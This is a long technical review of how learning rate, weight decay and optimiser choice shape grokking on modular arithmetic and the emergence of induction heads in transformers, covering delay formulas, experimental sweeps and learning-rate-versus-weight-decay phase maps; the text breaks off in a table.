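# How learning rate, weight decay and optimiser choice affect the abrupt emergence of learned mechanisms in neural networks

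## Abrupt learning and the training settings that can move it

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Each training step computes the loss, which measures the network's errors on some examples, and the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A rule called the optimiser then turns the gradient into a change to the weights. Nearly every optimiser has settings for the learning rate, η, which scales the change, and the weight decay, λ, which pulls the weights towards zero.

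The loss usually falls smoothly during training, but some abilities appear abruptly. A model's score on such an ability barely changes for a long time, then rises within a small part of the run, which researchers call a phase change. In a few cases they have traced the rise to a mechanism, or circuit, which is a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Most of what we know about how training settings affect these jumps comes from two cases, grokking in small networks that learn arithmetic and induction heads in language models.

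### Grokking and modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, the inputs 100 and 20 give 7. There are p² possible input pairs, or 12,769 for p = 113. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of these pairs and holds out the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 20 follows 19, and memorising the answers to the training pairs does not help with the held-out ones.

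In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) coined that term for generalisation to held-out data long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings. When it learned division modulo 97 from half of the division table, its training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The grokking delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalising.

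The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. With a large share of the table, the two accuracy curves rise almost together. On a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training share of 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. They took the median over seven random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights. Later experimenters therefore deliberately train on a small share. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the addition table modulo 97 (1,882 pairs).

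Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it has generalised. Their main model was a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the table, all of it at every step, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Over five seeds, training accuracy reached 100% early and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps. The mechanism turns addition into rotation:

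1. The embedding matrix, which converts each symbol into a vector, represents a and b by the cosines and sines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each number thus becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products by the angle-addition rule, $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and its counterpart for the sine. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, the two rotations become a single rotation by $w_k(a+b)$.
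3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks when c equals a + b mod 113.

A wave at a single frequency k would give some wrong answers a score almost as high as the right one. The main model adds waves at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak together only at the correct c. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies almost entirely on this mechanism.

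Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could follow it through training. They tracked the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 steps. From then until about step 9,400, the circular mechanism grew steadily while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. A gradual process can therefore underlie a jump in test accuracy, and a training setting might affect either one.

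### Induction heads

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A earlier and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after a second "Ada". This also works for names that never occurred in the training data.

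This normally takes two attention layers. A head determines which earlier positions to attend to by comparing the current token with the information stored at each one, and the position of B at first holds no record that A came before it. A head in an earlier layer adds that record by copying each token's identity one position forward. The induction head can then attend to positions whose predecessor was A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that ordinary one-layer models never formed such heads. When they altered the architecture so that each position also carried information about its predecessor, one-layer models showed the jump too.

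The usual measure is the prefix-matching score. The experimenter feeds the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row and records, for each token in the second copy, how much of the head's attention goes to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here α(i, j) is the share of attention from position i that falls on position j. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of language cannot produce a high score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses n = 50, or less for models with short contexts. The score measures only where a head attends, so a separate measurement is needed to show that the head also promotes B.

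Olsson and colleagues saw prefix-matching scores jump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In the same window, the models became much better at using long contexts. Loss was lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), then stayed there. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, too few to judge the exact shape of the rise.

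### SGD, AdamW and two kinds of weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient $g_t$ on a random batch of examples and moves the weights θ against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

One way to keep weights small is an L2 penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and hence λθ to the gradient. The update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

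so under plain SGD the penalty amounts to shrinking every weight by a fraction ηλ per step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the equivalence and notes that it already fails once SGD uses momentum, a running average of past gradients.

It fails more seriously under Adam, the optimiser family that dominates language-model training. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

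$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It corrects both for their start at zero (the corrected values carry hats) and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. AdamW adds weight decay outside this division:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

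where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With an L2 penalty, by contrast, λθ enters $g_t$ and passes through the division along with everything else. Take two weights of equal size whose gradients typically measure 1 and 0.01. As long as the penalty is small beside both gradients, Adam shrinks the second weight about 100 times as fast as the first, whereas AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, who introduced AdamW, proved that for an optimiser that rescales coordinates unequally no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) draws out a long-run difference: the size at which the weights settle depends on the magnitude of the gradients under Adam with L2, but not under AdamW.

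In grokking, the gradient of the training loss nearly vanishes after memorisation. If the L2 penalty then supplies almost all of $g_t$, λ cancels from the numerator and denominator of Adam's update, and each weight moves towards zero by about η per step whatever the value of λ. An experiment that reports "Adam with weight decay" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it used.

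The same λ can also give different amounts of decay in different papers, because Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, while the form above does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses the form above and lists λ = 0.1 as typical for large language models, a tenth of the value Nanda and colleagues used in their modular addition experiments. Because the decay term in this form is ηλθ, raising η at fixed λ also strengthens the decay.

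### Learning-rate schedules

Few large runs keep η constant. Warmup raises it from near zero to its peak at the start of training, which avoids large updates while Adam's averages are based on only a few gradients. Warmup can be negligibly short, as in the 10 updates used by Power and colleagues, or long enough to overlap with the abrupt change being studied. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the jump appeared at about 1 to 3 billion. They saw no sign that a scheduled change had triggered the jump, but η was still rising at the start of that range, so it is unclear from these runs when induction heads would have formed at a constant learning rate.

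After warmup, cosine decay lowers η along half a cosine wave, $\eta_t = \tfrac12\eta_{\max}(1+\cos(\pi t/T))$, where t is the number of steps since the peak and T is the planned length of the decay. η falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Because the schedule depends on T, two runs with different planned lengths have different learning rates at the same step.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds η at its peak for most of the run, then lowers it in a short final stretch. This is practical because one can extend the constant part without having fixed the total length in advance. A mechanism that forms early would do so during the warmup or the constant part.

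### Ways to change a jump, and ways to time it

A training setting may shift an abrupt jump in time, alter its steepness, prevent it, or lead the network to a different solution. Aoyama and colleagues separate the effects on time and steepness by fitting straight segments to the prefix-matching curve. The first bend marks the time of emergence, and the slope after it gives the steepness. Their main model was a two-layer network with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. They used three seeds for six configurations and one seed for the rest. Varying the batch size moved the bend without a significant effect on the slope. Raising the share of training passages with repeated word pairs steepened the slope but did not significantly move the bend. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. These experiments changed the data and batches rather than the optimiser,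 but the same distinctions apply to optimiser settings.

Prevention is the hardest of the four to establish, because a jump that doesn't appear within 40,000 steps may still appear later. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regulariser. Power and colleagues did see it on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, in a million-step run. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks, models and training budgets all differ.

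Networks that learn different solutions may have the same test accuracy, so the difference can go unnoticed. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) compared AdamW with Muon on addition modulo 97. Muon is an optimiser that replaces the update of a weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix. Both networks generalised, but AdamW concentrated the embedding on a few frequencies, while Muon left it spread almost evenly over all of them. Wang measured this spread with an average over the embedding and describes the measure as coarse, so the result does not show whether the two networks run different algorithms.

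Whether a jump comes earlier depends on how training time is measured. In the fits of Aoyama and colleagues, the number of updates before induction heads emerge scales with batch size $B$ as $B^{-0.37}$, while the number of tokens scales as $B^{0.63}$. Doubling the batch size therefore makes the jump happen after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. For experiments on the learning rate η, a third useful measure is the sum of η over all steps so far, which roughly tracks how far the optimiser could have moved the weights.

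The measured timing also depends on the score used. In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues examined, accuracy at completing A B ... A with B rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, because a completion counts as correct only when B is the most probable token. Thresholds for grokking vary too. Power and colleagues recorded when held-out accuracy first reached 99%, while Wang uses 95% and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses 80%. Some experimenters subtract the time taken to memorise the training data. For example, *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) measures the delay from the first update with 99% training accuracy.

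Accuracy can also reach a threshold and fall back. The first-crossing time is the step at which it first reaches the threshold, and the stable time is the step after which it stays there for the rest of the run. Wang reports both for AdamW at three learning rates, with a one-layer transformer, 40% of the table for training and four seeds per rate. The last column multiplies the first-crossing time by η, on the assumption that η stayed constant:

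| Learning rate | First-crossing time (steps) | Stable time (steps) | Summed learning rate at first crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 seeds) | 7,633 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 6,044 | 2.4 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 7,769 | 2.5 |

A tenfold higher learning rate makes grokking eight times as fast when measured by first crossing. It does not shorten the stable time, because the faster runs keep dropping below 95%. When training is measured by summed learning rate instead of steps, even the first crossing comes slightly later. Comparisons between optimisers can also reverse depending on the measure. In Wang's eight-seed comparison, a variant of Muon that needs less compute first crossed 95% at step 1,395 on average, against 1,750 for the standard version. However, it became stable only at step 3,800, whereas the standard version was stable from its first crossing.

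*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) uses an intermediate measure, the time of the first of five consecutive evaluations at or above 95%. This excludes brief crossings of the threshold but doesn't register a collapse thousands of steps later. Stable time does register such a collapse, but it depends on when the experimenter stops the run, because a single dip near the end of a long run moves stable time to the end.

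## How weight decay sets the length of the grokking delay

Power and colleagues made the first comparison of regularisers, techniques that discourage a network from memorising, in the same paper that introduced grokking. They used the permutation task and gave every run 100,000 steps. For each setting, they measured how held-out accuracy depended on the share of the table used for training, with three seeds per share. The baseline was Adam with η = 0.001 and no weight decay. They compared this with gradients computed over the whole training set, random noise in the updates or the weights, dropout (which switches off random activations during training), learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.003, and AdamW with λ = 1.

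Weight decay helped most, more than halving the training data the network needed compared with most other settings. Noise also helped, and the learning rate η had to lie within about a factor of ten. AdamW still helped, but less, when it pulled the weights towards their initial values instead of zero. Power and colleagues concluded that the advantage of small weights explains only part of weight decay's benefit.

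With all of these settings, the network fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so the differences between them arose afterwards. A network that can generalise from less data in a fixed time probably generalises sooner from a given amount of data. However, the comparison includes only one non-zero value of λ, so it cannot show how the delay varies with λ.

### Why decay favours the generalising mechanism

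Nanda and colleagues divided their modular addition run into memorisation, circuit formation (the gradual growth of the rotation mechanism) and cleanup, which ended around step 14,000. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation, then dropped sharply during cleanup. They concluded that weight decay probably drives both the growth of the rotation mechanism and the removal of the memorised answers. If so, λ should affect the whole delay, not just the final jump.

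In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that weight decay favours the mechanism that uses its weights more efficiently. Both the memorising and the generalising circuit add to the logit of the correct answer on training examples (a logit is the score a network gives a candidate answer before converting scores into probabilities). A larger logit lowers the training loss, so the gradient strengthens both circuits, while decay weakens both. The circuit that produces a given logit with smaller weights loses less to decay for the same benefit, and over time it takes over.

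The network memorises first because it learns memorisation faster. But a memorising circuit has to store every training pair separately, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The rotation mechanism handles all pairs with the same weights, so memorisation should be more efficient only when the training set is small enough. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already generalised and training them further on such a set, and test accuracy fell.

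### Deriving the delay

The efficiency argument explains the direction of the change but not how long it takes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) derived a duration from the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. They first trained networks while holding the norm fixed at different values. When the training set was small, the training loss was close to zero at any norm above a critical value, but the test loss was low only near that value. A network that starts with a larger norm therefore quickly fits the training data, after which the training loss provides almost no gradient and only weight decay reduces the norm.

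If the gradient really is zero after memorisation, the AdamW update reduces to $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\theta_t$. The norm N shrinks by the same factor at every step:

$$N_t = N_0(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx N_0\, e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Setting $N_t$ equal to the critical norm $N_c$ gives the delay:

$$t = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{N_0}{N_c}$$

The factor 1/(ηλ) is the decay timescale, the number of steps in which decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of e. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it is 1,000 steps. If the norm has to fall to a third of its value, the delay is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 times the timescale, or about 1,100 steps. Reducing λ to 0.1 lengthens the delay to about 11,000 steps. The norm ratio matters much less, because the delay depends only on its logarithm. Doubling the ratio from 3 to 6 adds about 700 steps at λ = 1.

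Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a small fully connected network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples, with η = 0.0003. They doubled the usual initial weights and varied λ between 0.03 and 1. The time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ. When they halved the initial weights instead, the network generalised quickly at every λ. They say only that the optimiser was Adam, but the result suggests decoupled decay, since λ would have had little effect with an L2 penalty.

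The same researchers also almost eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task by holding the weight norm at a small value throughout training. This is the most direct evidence that a large norm contributes to the delay, because they changed the norm itself.

### Testing the dependence on λ in transformers

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, ran the most careful test. He trained transformers on half of the addition table modulo 53, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512. He tried six values of λ from 0.3 to 3, with 12 seeds for each. He measured training and test accuracy at every step and defined the delay as the time between training accuracy first crossing 99% and test accuracy doing the same. The formula predicts a delay proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$. The measured delay was proportional to $\lambda^{-1.02}$ in one-layer transformers and $\lambda^{-0.95}$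 in two-layer transformers.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, varied λ for a one-layer transformer trained on half of the table modulo 97, with the same η and ten seeds per value. The step at which the network generalised fell from 12,700 at λ = 0.1 to 2,100 at λ = 1, a sixfold drop, whereas the formula predicts a tenfold one. They attribute the shortfall to differences in the norm, but a simpler explanation is that these step counts include the time before memorisation. Their norm-adjusted values imply that the delay itself fell from about 12,000 to about 1,000 steps.

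They also report that no network grokked at λ = 0.01, and attribute this to the lack of a norm gap. But those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, and the decay timescale at this setting is 100,000. The formula would not predict grokking that early either, so the result is weak evidence about whether these networks would eventually generalise.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses less training data (20% of the table) and reports much longer delays. It sweeps λ with three seeds per value, using a four-layer fully connected network trained with SGD with momentum and a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. For each experiment, the table below compares the reduction in delay with the reduction the formula predicts for a fixed norm ratio. The figures for Schiffman come from his fitted exponents.

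| Experiment | Increase in λ | Predicted shortening | Measured shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiffman, one layer | 0.3 to 3 | 10× | 10.5× |
| Schiffman, two layers | 0.3 to 3 | 10× | 8.9× |
| Truong and colleagues | 0.1 to 1 | 10× | about 12× |
| *Systematic Empirical Study*, fully connected | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10× | 8.7× |
| *Systematic Empirical Study*, transformer | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5× | 5.7× |
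| *Systematic Empirical Study*, transformer | 0.5 to 5 | 10× | 1.5× |

The last row is a clear exception. The mean delay was 35,000 steps at λ = 0.5, 44,000 at λ = 1, 65,000 at λ = 2 and 24,000 at λ = 5. The low value at λ = 5 is doubtful, because a repeat of the comparison with five seeds gave a mean of 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. Beyond some point, stronger decay seems to stop shortening the delay in this setting, whereas in Schiffman's networks the delay kept shrinking up to λ = 3. The cause of this difference is unclear, since the two set-ups differ in the share of training data, network width and batch size. In several of these experiments, even stronger decay prevented the network from memorising at all.

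### Another model with the same prediction

An exponent near −1 does not by itself show that grokking happens at a critical norm. Schiffman derives the same exponent from the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct answer exceeds the others. In the rotation mechanism each frequency k contributes to the margin in proportion to its amplitude and to $\psi_k = 1-\cos(2\pi k/p)$. After memorisation, decay shrinks all the amplitudes, and the gradient makes small corrections to keep the training loss near zero. Schiffman assumes that these corrections favour the frequencies that add most to the margin and that their size is proportional to λ. The margin m then follows

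$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\eta\lambda\, m + c\,\eta\lambda \sum_k \psi_k^2$$

where c is a constant. The sum equals 3p/4 for odd p, so a larger modulus, which offers more usable frequencies, makes the margin grow faster. Starting from m = 0, the time to reach the margin needed for generalisation is

$$t = -\Omega\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right), \qquad \Omega \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

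Below the modulus $p_{\text{crit}}$ the margin never becomes large enough, and well above it the delay is roughly proportional to 1/p.

Schiffman fitted Ω and $p_{\text{crit}}$ to runs with seven moduli from 31 to 101 at λ = 1, again with 12 seeds each. For two-layer transformers he obtained Ω ≈ 3,800 and $p_{\text{crit}}$ ≈ 21. The fitted curve gives a delay of about 4,300 steps at p = 31, 1,900 at p = 53 and 890 at p = 101, and closely matches the measurements. However, the decay timescale in these runs is 1,000 steps, so the fitted Ω implies that the process takes almost four times as long as the idealised equation predicts. Schiffman includes the effects of AdamW in Ω, so the model explains the shape of the curve but not its scale.

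A larger modulus also means more training pairs, which could shorten the delay. To check this, Schiffman gave networks more examples at p = 31, with three seeds per setting. Some networks learned several separate copies of the table, each with its own symbols, and others learned one table in which every number had several names. The delays stayed within 34% of the curve for p = 31, whereas predictions based on the number of examples were off by a factor of two to four.

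The evidence for a critical modulus is weaker. Networks with p = 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps, as the model predicts. But even at p = 17 there are fewer than 150 training pairs, so a lack of data might explain the failures equally well.

Truong and colleagues observed the same trend. In their one-layer transformers, the delay fell from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127, with seven seeds per modulus. They attributed this to the norm. Networks with a larger modulus had a smaller norm when they memorised and a larger one after they generalised, so the norm had to fall less. Putting the measured norms into the formula for decay alone gives delays of about 1,680 steps at p = 53 and 1,000 at p = 127. These are the right order of magnitude, but the measured delay fell much more than the formula predicts.

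Both models predict a delay proportional to 1/λ because, in both, only weight decay drives change once the network has memorised the training data, so λ sets the speed of that change. The experiments with exponents near −1 are therefore good evidence that decay drives the transition, but we cannot tell from them whether the transition ends at a particular norm or a particular margin.

Schiffman's model also predicts that weight decay will spread the computation over more frequencies after the network generalises. Decay penalises squared amplitudes, so using many frequencies weakly incurs a smaller penalty than using a few strongly. Splitting the work between two equally useful frequencies, each at half the amplitude, halves the total squared norm. To test this, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers at p = 53, copied each one shortly after it had generalised, and turned decay off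 in one copy. By 20,000 passes over the data, the part of the activations that carried the computation had grown from about 15 to 50 dimensions in the copies that kept λ = 1, and these copies used nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. The copies without decay kept a compact solution. Dropout was on in both, so decay accounts for the difference.

Weight decay can thus change the learned mechanism long after test accuracy has stopped changing. The extent of this change must depend on other settings too, since Nanda and colleagues also trained their main network with λ = 1, yet it relied on only five frequencies.

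### Is there a critical norm?

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* offers evidence for a common weight norm at generalisation. Across five networks of width 512, three fully connected and two transformers, the root-mean-square size of the weights at generalisation averaged 0.0219 (standard deviation 0.0032). The experiment had one seed per network and recorded the norm every 2,000 steps. A network of width 256 generalised at 0.0695.

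This experiment also compared two networks with different activation functions, which a network applies to the output of each neuron. One used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the other used GELU, a smooth alternative. Both generalised at almost the same norm, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long (180,000 steps against 26,000). The experimenters concluded that the activation function determines how quickly weight decay brings the norm down to a fixed threshold.

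The factor of 6.9 is misleading, because the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At equal decay the GELU network took 54,000 steps, making it 3.3 times as fast. Even this smaller difference is hard to reconcile with the derivation, because the two networks started with the same norm, ended with nearly the same norm and had the same η and λ. If decay alone had been shrinking their weights, the delays would have been almost identical. The activation function can only have affected the delay through the gradient.

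The transformers in this experiment depart even further from the formula. At λ = 1, the typical weight fell about fivefold, from 0.126 at the start of training to 0.0254 at grokking. Decay alone would take 1,600 steps to do this, but the delay was 58,000 steps. The norm may have risen during memorisation, which would make the total reduction larger, but even a hundredfold reduction would take only 4,600 steps.

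A likely explanation is that the norm fell early to a level where the gradient balanced decay, and the network generalised much later. In all of these runs, the norm dropped quickly towards a low plateau. A network on a plateau has roughly the same norm whenever it generalises, so similar values would not indicate a threshold. The transformer with λ = 5 generalised at a norm of 0.0160, well below that of the transformer with λ = 1. This difference is consistent with the explanation, because stronger decay would lower a balance point but should not move a fixed threshold.

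### What the logarithmic law proves

Truong and colleagues present the derivation as a theorem. They state that the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio and inversely proportional to the rate of contraction, with matching upper and lower bounds. The bounds apply to the time the squared norm takes to fall from its value at memorisation to its value after grokking. To derive them, they assume that the gradient is exactly zero for all weights that fit the training data.

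To link a smaller norm to generalisation, Truong and colleagues further assume that the test loss stays above its minimum as long as the norm is too large. They also claim to prove that a delay requires the memorising solution to have the larger norm, but their proof only rules out a delay "under the norm-separation mechanism" and leaves other mechanisms open. Nor do they prove that the memorising solution has the larger norm, because their lower bound for the ratio of the two norms is positive but not necessarily above one. Their experiments on modular addition did show this gap, with the squared norm falling by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5.

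Their measurements are also evidence against a zero gradient. Weight decay alone would shrink every weight by ηλ = 0.1% per step, and so shrink the squared norm by about 0.2%. After memorisation, the squared norm approached its final value more slowly, at about 0.14% per step, which suggests that gradients were pushing the weights back up. Their conclusion that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 41% comes from comparing the measured rate with 0.1%, which is the rate for the weights, not the squared norm.

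Under these conditions the formula still gives a reasonable estimate for modular addition. At p = 97 it predicts a delay of about 1,320 steps from the norms, and the measured delay was 950. It does much worse on modular multiplication with the same network and settings, where the logarithm of the norm ratio was only 21% larger but the delay was 3.5 times as long.

Truong and colleagues also use the law at the moment of memorisation to predict the delay, and report a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds with identical settings. The delay varied by only about 19% between those seeds, so predicting the average every time would have been more accurate. They also trained 15 networks on sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few selected input bits contain an odd number of ones. All 15 generalised as soon as they fitted the training data or earlier, and their final norm was larger than at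 memorisation. This is consistent with the law but tests it only weakly, because there was no delay to measure.

### When gradients still matter

The assumption of negligible gradients is especially likely to fail under AdamW. The optimiser divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so even a very small gradient can move a weight by almost η per step if it keeps the same sign. For a weight of 0.02, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay removes 0.00002 per step, one-fiftieth of the largest step the gradient can typically cause. A gradient that is only slightly consistent from step to step can therefore cancel the decay.

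Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument requires an active gradient. Decay weakens both circuits, and the gradient has to rebuild the lost logits through the more efficient one. How long this takes depends on how easily the network can find and strengthen that circuit. This may vary with the task, the activation function and the amount of data even when the norms are similar, which would fit the results for multiplication and ReLU. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, so decay is not the only possible cause of the transition.

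Under the formula, the delay should also be inversely proportional to η. Truong and colleagues tested this at λ = 1 and p = 97 with five seeds per learning rate, counting steps from the start of training. Halving η from 0.002 to 0.001 roughly doubled the time to generalise, from 840 to 1,760 steps, as predicted. Reducing η to 0.0001 increased the time to about 100,000 steps, which is 57 times as long rather than the predicted ten, and one of the five networks did not generalise at all. In these runs, the lowest learning rate delayed grokking by far more than slower decay can explain, so two settings with the same product ηλ need not have the same delay.

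## Maps of learning rate against weight decay

The long delays at low η suggest that the delay depends on more than the product ηλ, so sweeping only one setting may not be enough. Several groups have therefore varied both. They train one network for each pair of values and mark its outcome on a grid, often called a phase diagram.

### Four outcomes

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) includes early maps of this kind for a deliberately simple model. The model assigns each number a trainable vector (its embedding), adds the vectors of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a small fully connected network, the decoder. The task was ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 9, with 45 of the 55 possible pairs used for training.

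This model can generalise if its embeddings form a regular pattern. Suppose it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and also outputs 14. When the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, all pairs with the same answer have equal embedding sums. Liu and colleagues approximated the embeddings' movement as gradient descent on a simplified loss that penalises unequal sums. In this approximation, the pattern takes a few multiples of 1/(rη) steps to form, where η is the learning rate of the embeddings and r depends on which pairs are in the training set. Below a training share of about 40%, r is usually zero and the pattern doesn't form. The calculation omits weight decay. It matched the trend in real networks but not the exact times.

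The decoder can also fit the training pairs without any pattern, by memorising them, so the outcome depends on whether the embeddings or the decoder learn faster. Liu and colleagues trained the embeddings with Adam and no decay, and the decoder with AdamW. They sorted the runs by whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps:

- Comprehension: training and held-out accuracy both pass 90%, less than 1,000 steps apart.
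- Grokking: both pass 90%, but at least 1,000 steps apart.
- Memorisation: only training accuracy passes 90%.
- Confusion: neither does.

With the embeddings' learning rate fixed at 0.001, a decoder with a high learning rate memorised the training data when weight decay was low and failed to fit it when weight decay was high. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on the map, so Liu and colleagues suggested that it results from poorly tuned settings. They made a similar map for a transformer learning addition modulo 53, where moderate weight decay on the decoder sped up generalisation considerably, which it had not done in the simple model. Heavy dropout cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

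These maps hold the initial weights fixed, but changing those weights can also move a network from one region to another. Liu and colleagues showed this in *Omnigrok*, where they induced delayed generalisation with large initial weights and removed the delay with small ones.

The boundaries also depend on the task. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer never generalised on addition modulo 53 with λ = 1, but grokked with λ = 5. They attributed this to the smaller table, which is easier to memorise. The amount of data probably matters too, since Schiffman's networks grokked at the same modulus with λ = 1 when trained on half of the table. For addition modulo 401, Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalisation at all six values of λ they tried, from 0.3 to 8.

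*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) shows the same trend across whole maps. The task was to compute $x^y$ modulo m, for seven values of m from 97 to 1,997. As m grew, the memorisation cells disappeared and comprehension cells took up more of the map, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate m. The paper counts a run as comprehension if held-out accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. This criterion does not depend on the speed of training, unlike the 1,000-step limit used for the earlier maps, where a low learning rate can change a run's classification from comprehension to grokking just by slowing training.

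### A fine grid under SGD

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues made much finer maps for *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They trained 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates (0.005 to 1,000) and 45 values of λ (0.0000001 to 0.001). Each network trained on 368 of the 529 pairs at every step for 60,000 steps. They used SGD without momentum and applied weight decay as an L2 penalty, which for this optimiser is the same as decoupled decay. All runs used the same seed.

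The learning rates are much larger than the 0.001 typical of AdamW because the loss averages the squared error over 8,464 numbers (368 examples with 23 outputs each). This makes the gradients very small, so SGD needs a large η to compensate.

At low λ, networks with a small η memorised and those with a larger η generalised. For each value of λ, Pracher and colleagues placed the boundary between the last memorising learning rate and the first one that generalised. Between λ = 0.00001 and 0.0003, the boundary followed

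$$\eta = \frac{A}{\lambda}, \qquad A \approx 1.69\times 10^{-5}$$

At λ = 0.0001, for example, a network needed a learning rate of at least about 0.17.

Along this boundary the decay timescale 1/(ηλ) is 1/A, or about 59,000 steps, which is almost exactly the length of the runs. Among the networks that generalised, the median time to 80% held-out accuracy was 0.92 decay timescales. The boundary therefore seems to separate networks that had time to generalise from those that did not. In longer runs the boundary should move to lower learning rates, turning part of the memorisation region into a grokking region.

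The map also doesn't show where the delay disappears, because Pracher and colleagues labelled a run as grokking if both accuracies ended above 90%, even if they rose at nearly the same time. The grokking region therefore includes runs that Liu and colleagues would call comprehension.

They made a second map with 7,560 fully connected networks, each with one hidden layer and 24,000 steps of training. Here A was about $1.09\times10^{-4}$, so networks at the boundary had trained for 2.6 decay timescales. Four runs from this map illustrate the possible outcomes:

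| Learning rate | Weight decay | Decay timescale (steps) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | 34,900 | Memorised the training data |
| 2.36 | 0.000118 | 3,580 | Reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300 |
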